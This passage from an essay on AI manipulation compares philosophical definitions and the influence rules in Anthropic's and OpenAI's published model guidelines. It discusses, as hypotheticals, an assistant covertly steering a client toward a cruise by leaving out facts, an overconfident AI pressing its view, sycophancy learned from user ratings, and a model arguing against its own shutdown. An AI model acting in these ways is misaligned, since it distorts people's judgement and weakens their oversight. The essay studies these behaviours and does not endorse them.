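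Other accounts look elsewhere. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, in which someone covertly exploits another person's weaknesses to direct their decisions. On that view, what matters is whether the client can see what the assistant is doing. Philosophers who think that manipulation bypasses reason look at how the message works on her. The three accounts treat the AIs in this debate differently:

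| Account of manipulation | Indifferent assistant that copies a brochure | Disagreeable nerd | Sincere believer in something false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No, if the client can see that it is a brochure | No | No |
| Bypassed reason | Yes, if it works through sunsets and not through reasons | No | No, if it relies on argument |
| Carelessness about reasons | Yes, if the assistant wants her to read on or book | No | No |

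None of the three definitions counts the nerd as a manipulator, which suggests that Byrnes's preferred AI needn't be one just because it tries to change beliefs. But they don't count the sincere believer as one either. That seems to be the right use of the word, since we call such a person mistaken, not manipulative. It also means that an AI could avoid manipulation entirely, by any of these definitions, and still lead its principal to a disastrous conclusion.

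Klenk's account helps with Byrnes's objection because it identifies something an AI could care about other than what people conclude, namely whether they see the reasons. These two motives would lead to different behaviour if the reasons changed. If workers cleared the landslide and reopened the paths, an assistant that cared whether the client saw the reasons would tell her at once, even though this would weaken the case for the cruise it had just been explaining. An assistant that cared about her choosing the cruise would look for another argument, such as the weather.

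The difference between wanting people to understand and wanting them to agree is harder to see in a very confident AI. Once it has reached a conclusion, it will expect anyone who understands the reasons to agree, and it will take disagreement as a sign that they don't understand yet. It then has as much reason to explain again as an AI that wanted agreement all along. Demski's idea of a legitimate change of mind would rule out some of what it might try next, but not the repeated explaining. So such an AI would also need some reason to doubt itself when people who have followed the argument aren't convinced, and a willingness to stop explaining when they ask it to.

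### What developers tell their models

AI companies already take a position on this in the rules they publish for how their models should influence people. Neither of the best-known documents requires a model to be completely indifferent to what people conclude. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, released in January 2026, focuses on the methods Claude uses. Claude may try to change people's beliefs with evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments, and may appeal to their emotions or interests where the appeal is accurate and relevant. It may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Anthropic also wants Claude to volunteer information that a user would probably want, which would include the landslide.

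The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec put more weight on the aim. They forbid a model to steer users, directly or indirectly, in pursuit of its own agenda, and they count selective emphasis and leaving out relevant facts as steering. This is close to the proposal that an AI should have no stake in what people end up wanting. But OpenAI doesn't expect its models to be neutral about facts. It expects them to point out relevant things that a user may not want to hear, which is part of what makes Byrnes's nerd disagreeable.

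The two approaches would differ most over an AI that used only good arguments to persuade people of its own view. Its methods would satisfy Anthropic's list, but OpenAI's rule would forbid the project if the view amounted to an agenda. The gap is smaller in practice, since Anthropic also tells Claude to be wary of promoting its own opinions. This is partly because Claude talks to so many people that nudging them all in one direction could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Anthropic allows Claude to disagree openly with a decision to retrain it or shut it down, but not to resist through deception or sabotage. Claude could therefore argue honestly against a shutdown, which an AI with no stake in its principal's wishes would have no reason to do.

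Both companies use openness as a check. Anthropic treats it as a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, or expects that they would be upset to find out. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a model should be willing to speak publicly about any way it tries to influence users. These checks would rule out the slanted discussion of a model spec and the assistant secretly trying to sell cruises, but would permit the signed note.

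They work only on influence that the AI knows about. A sincere believer would disclose everything it was doing, and so would Wei Dai's honest AI, which gave too much weight to some kinds of moral argument without realising it. A model that had learned to agree with people because they rewarded agreement might have nothing to disclose either. And if users reward conversations that distort their judgement, as the results of Sharma and colleagues suggest, training on their ratings could push a model away from the written rules without any change to the rules themselves.
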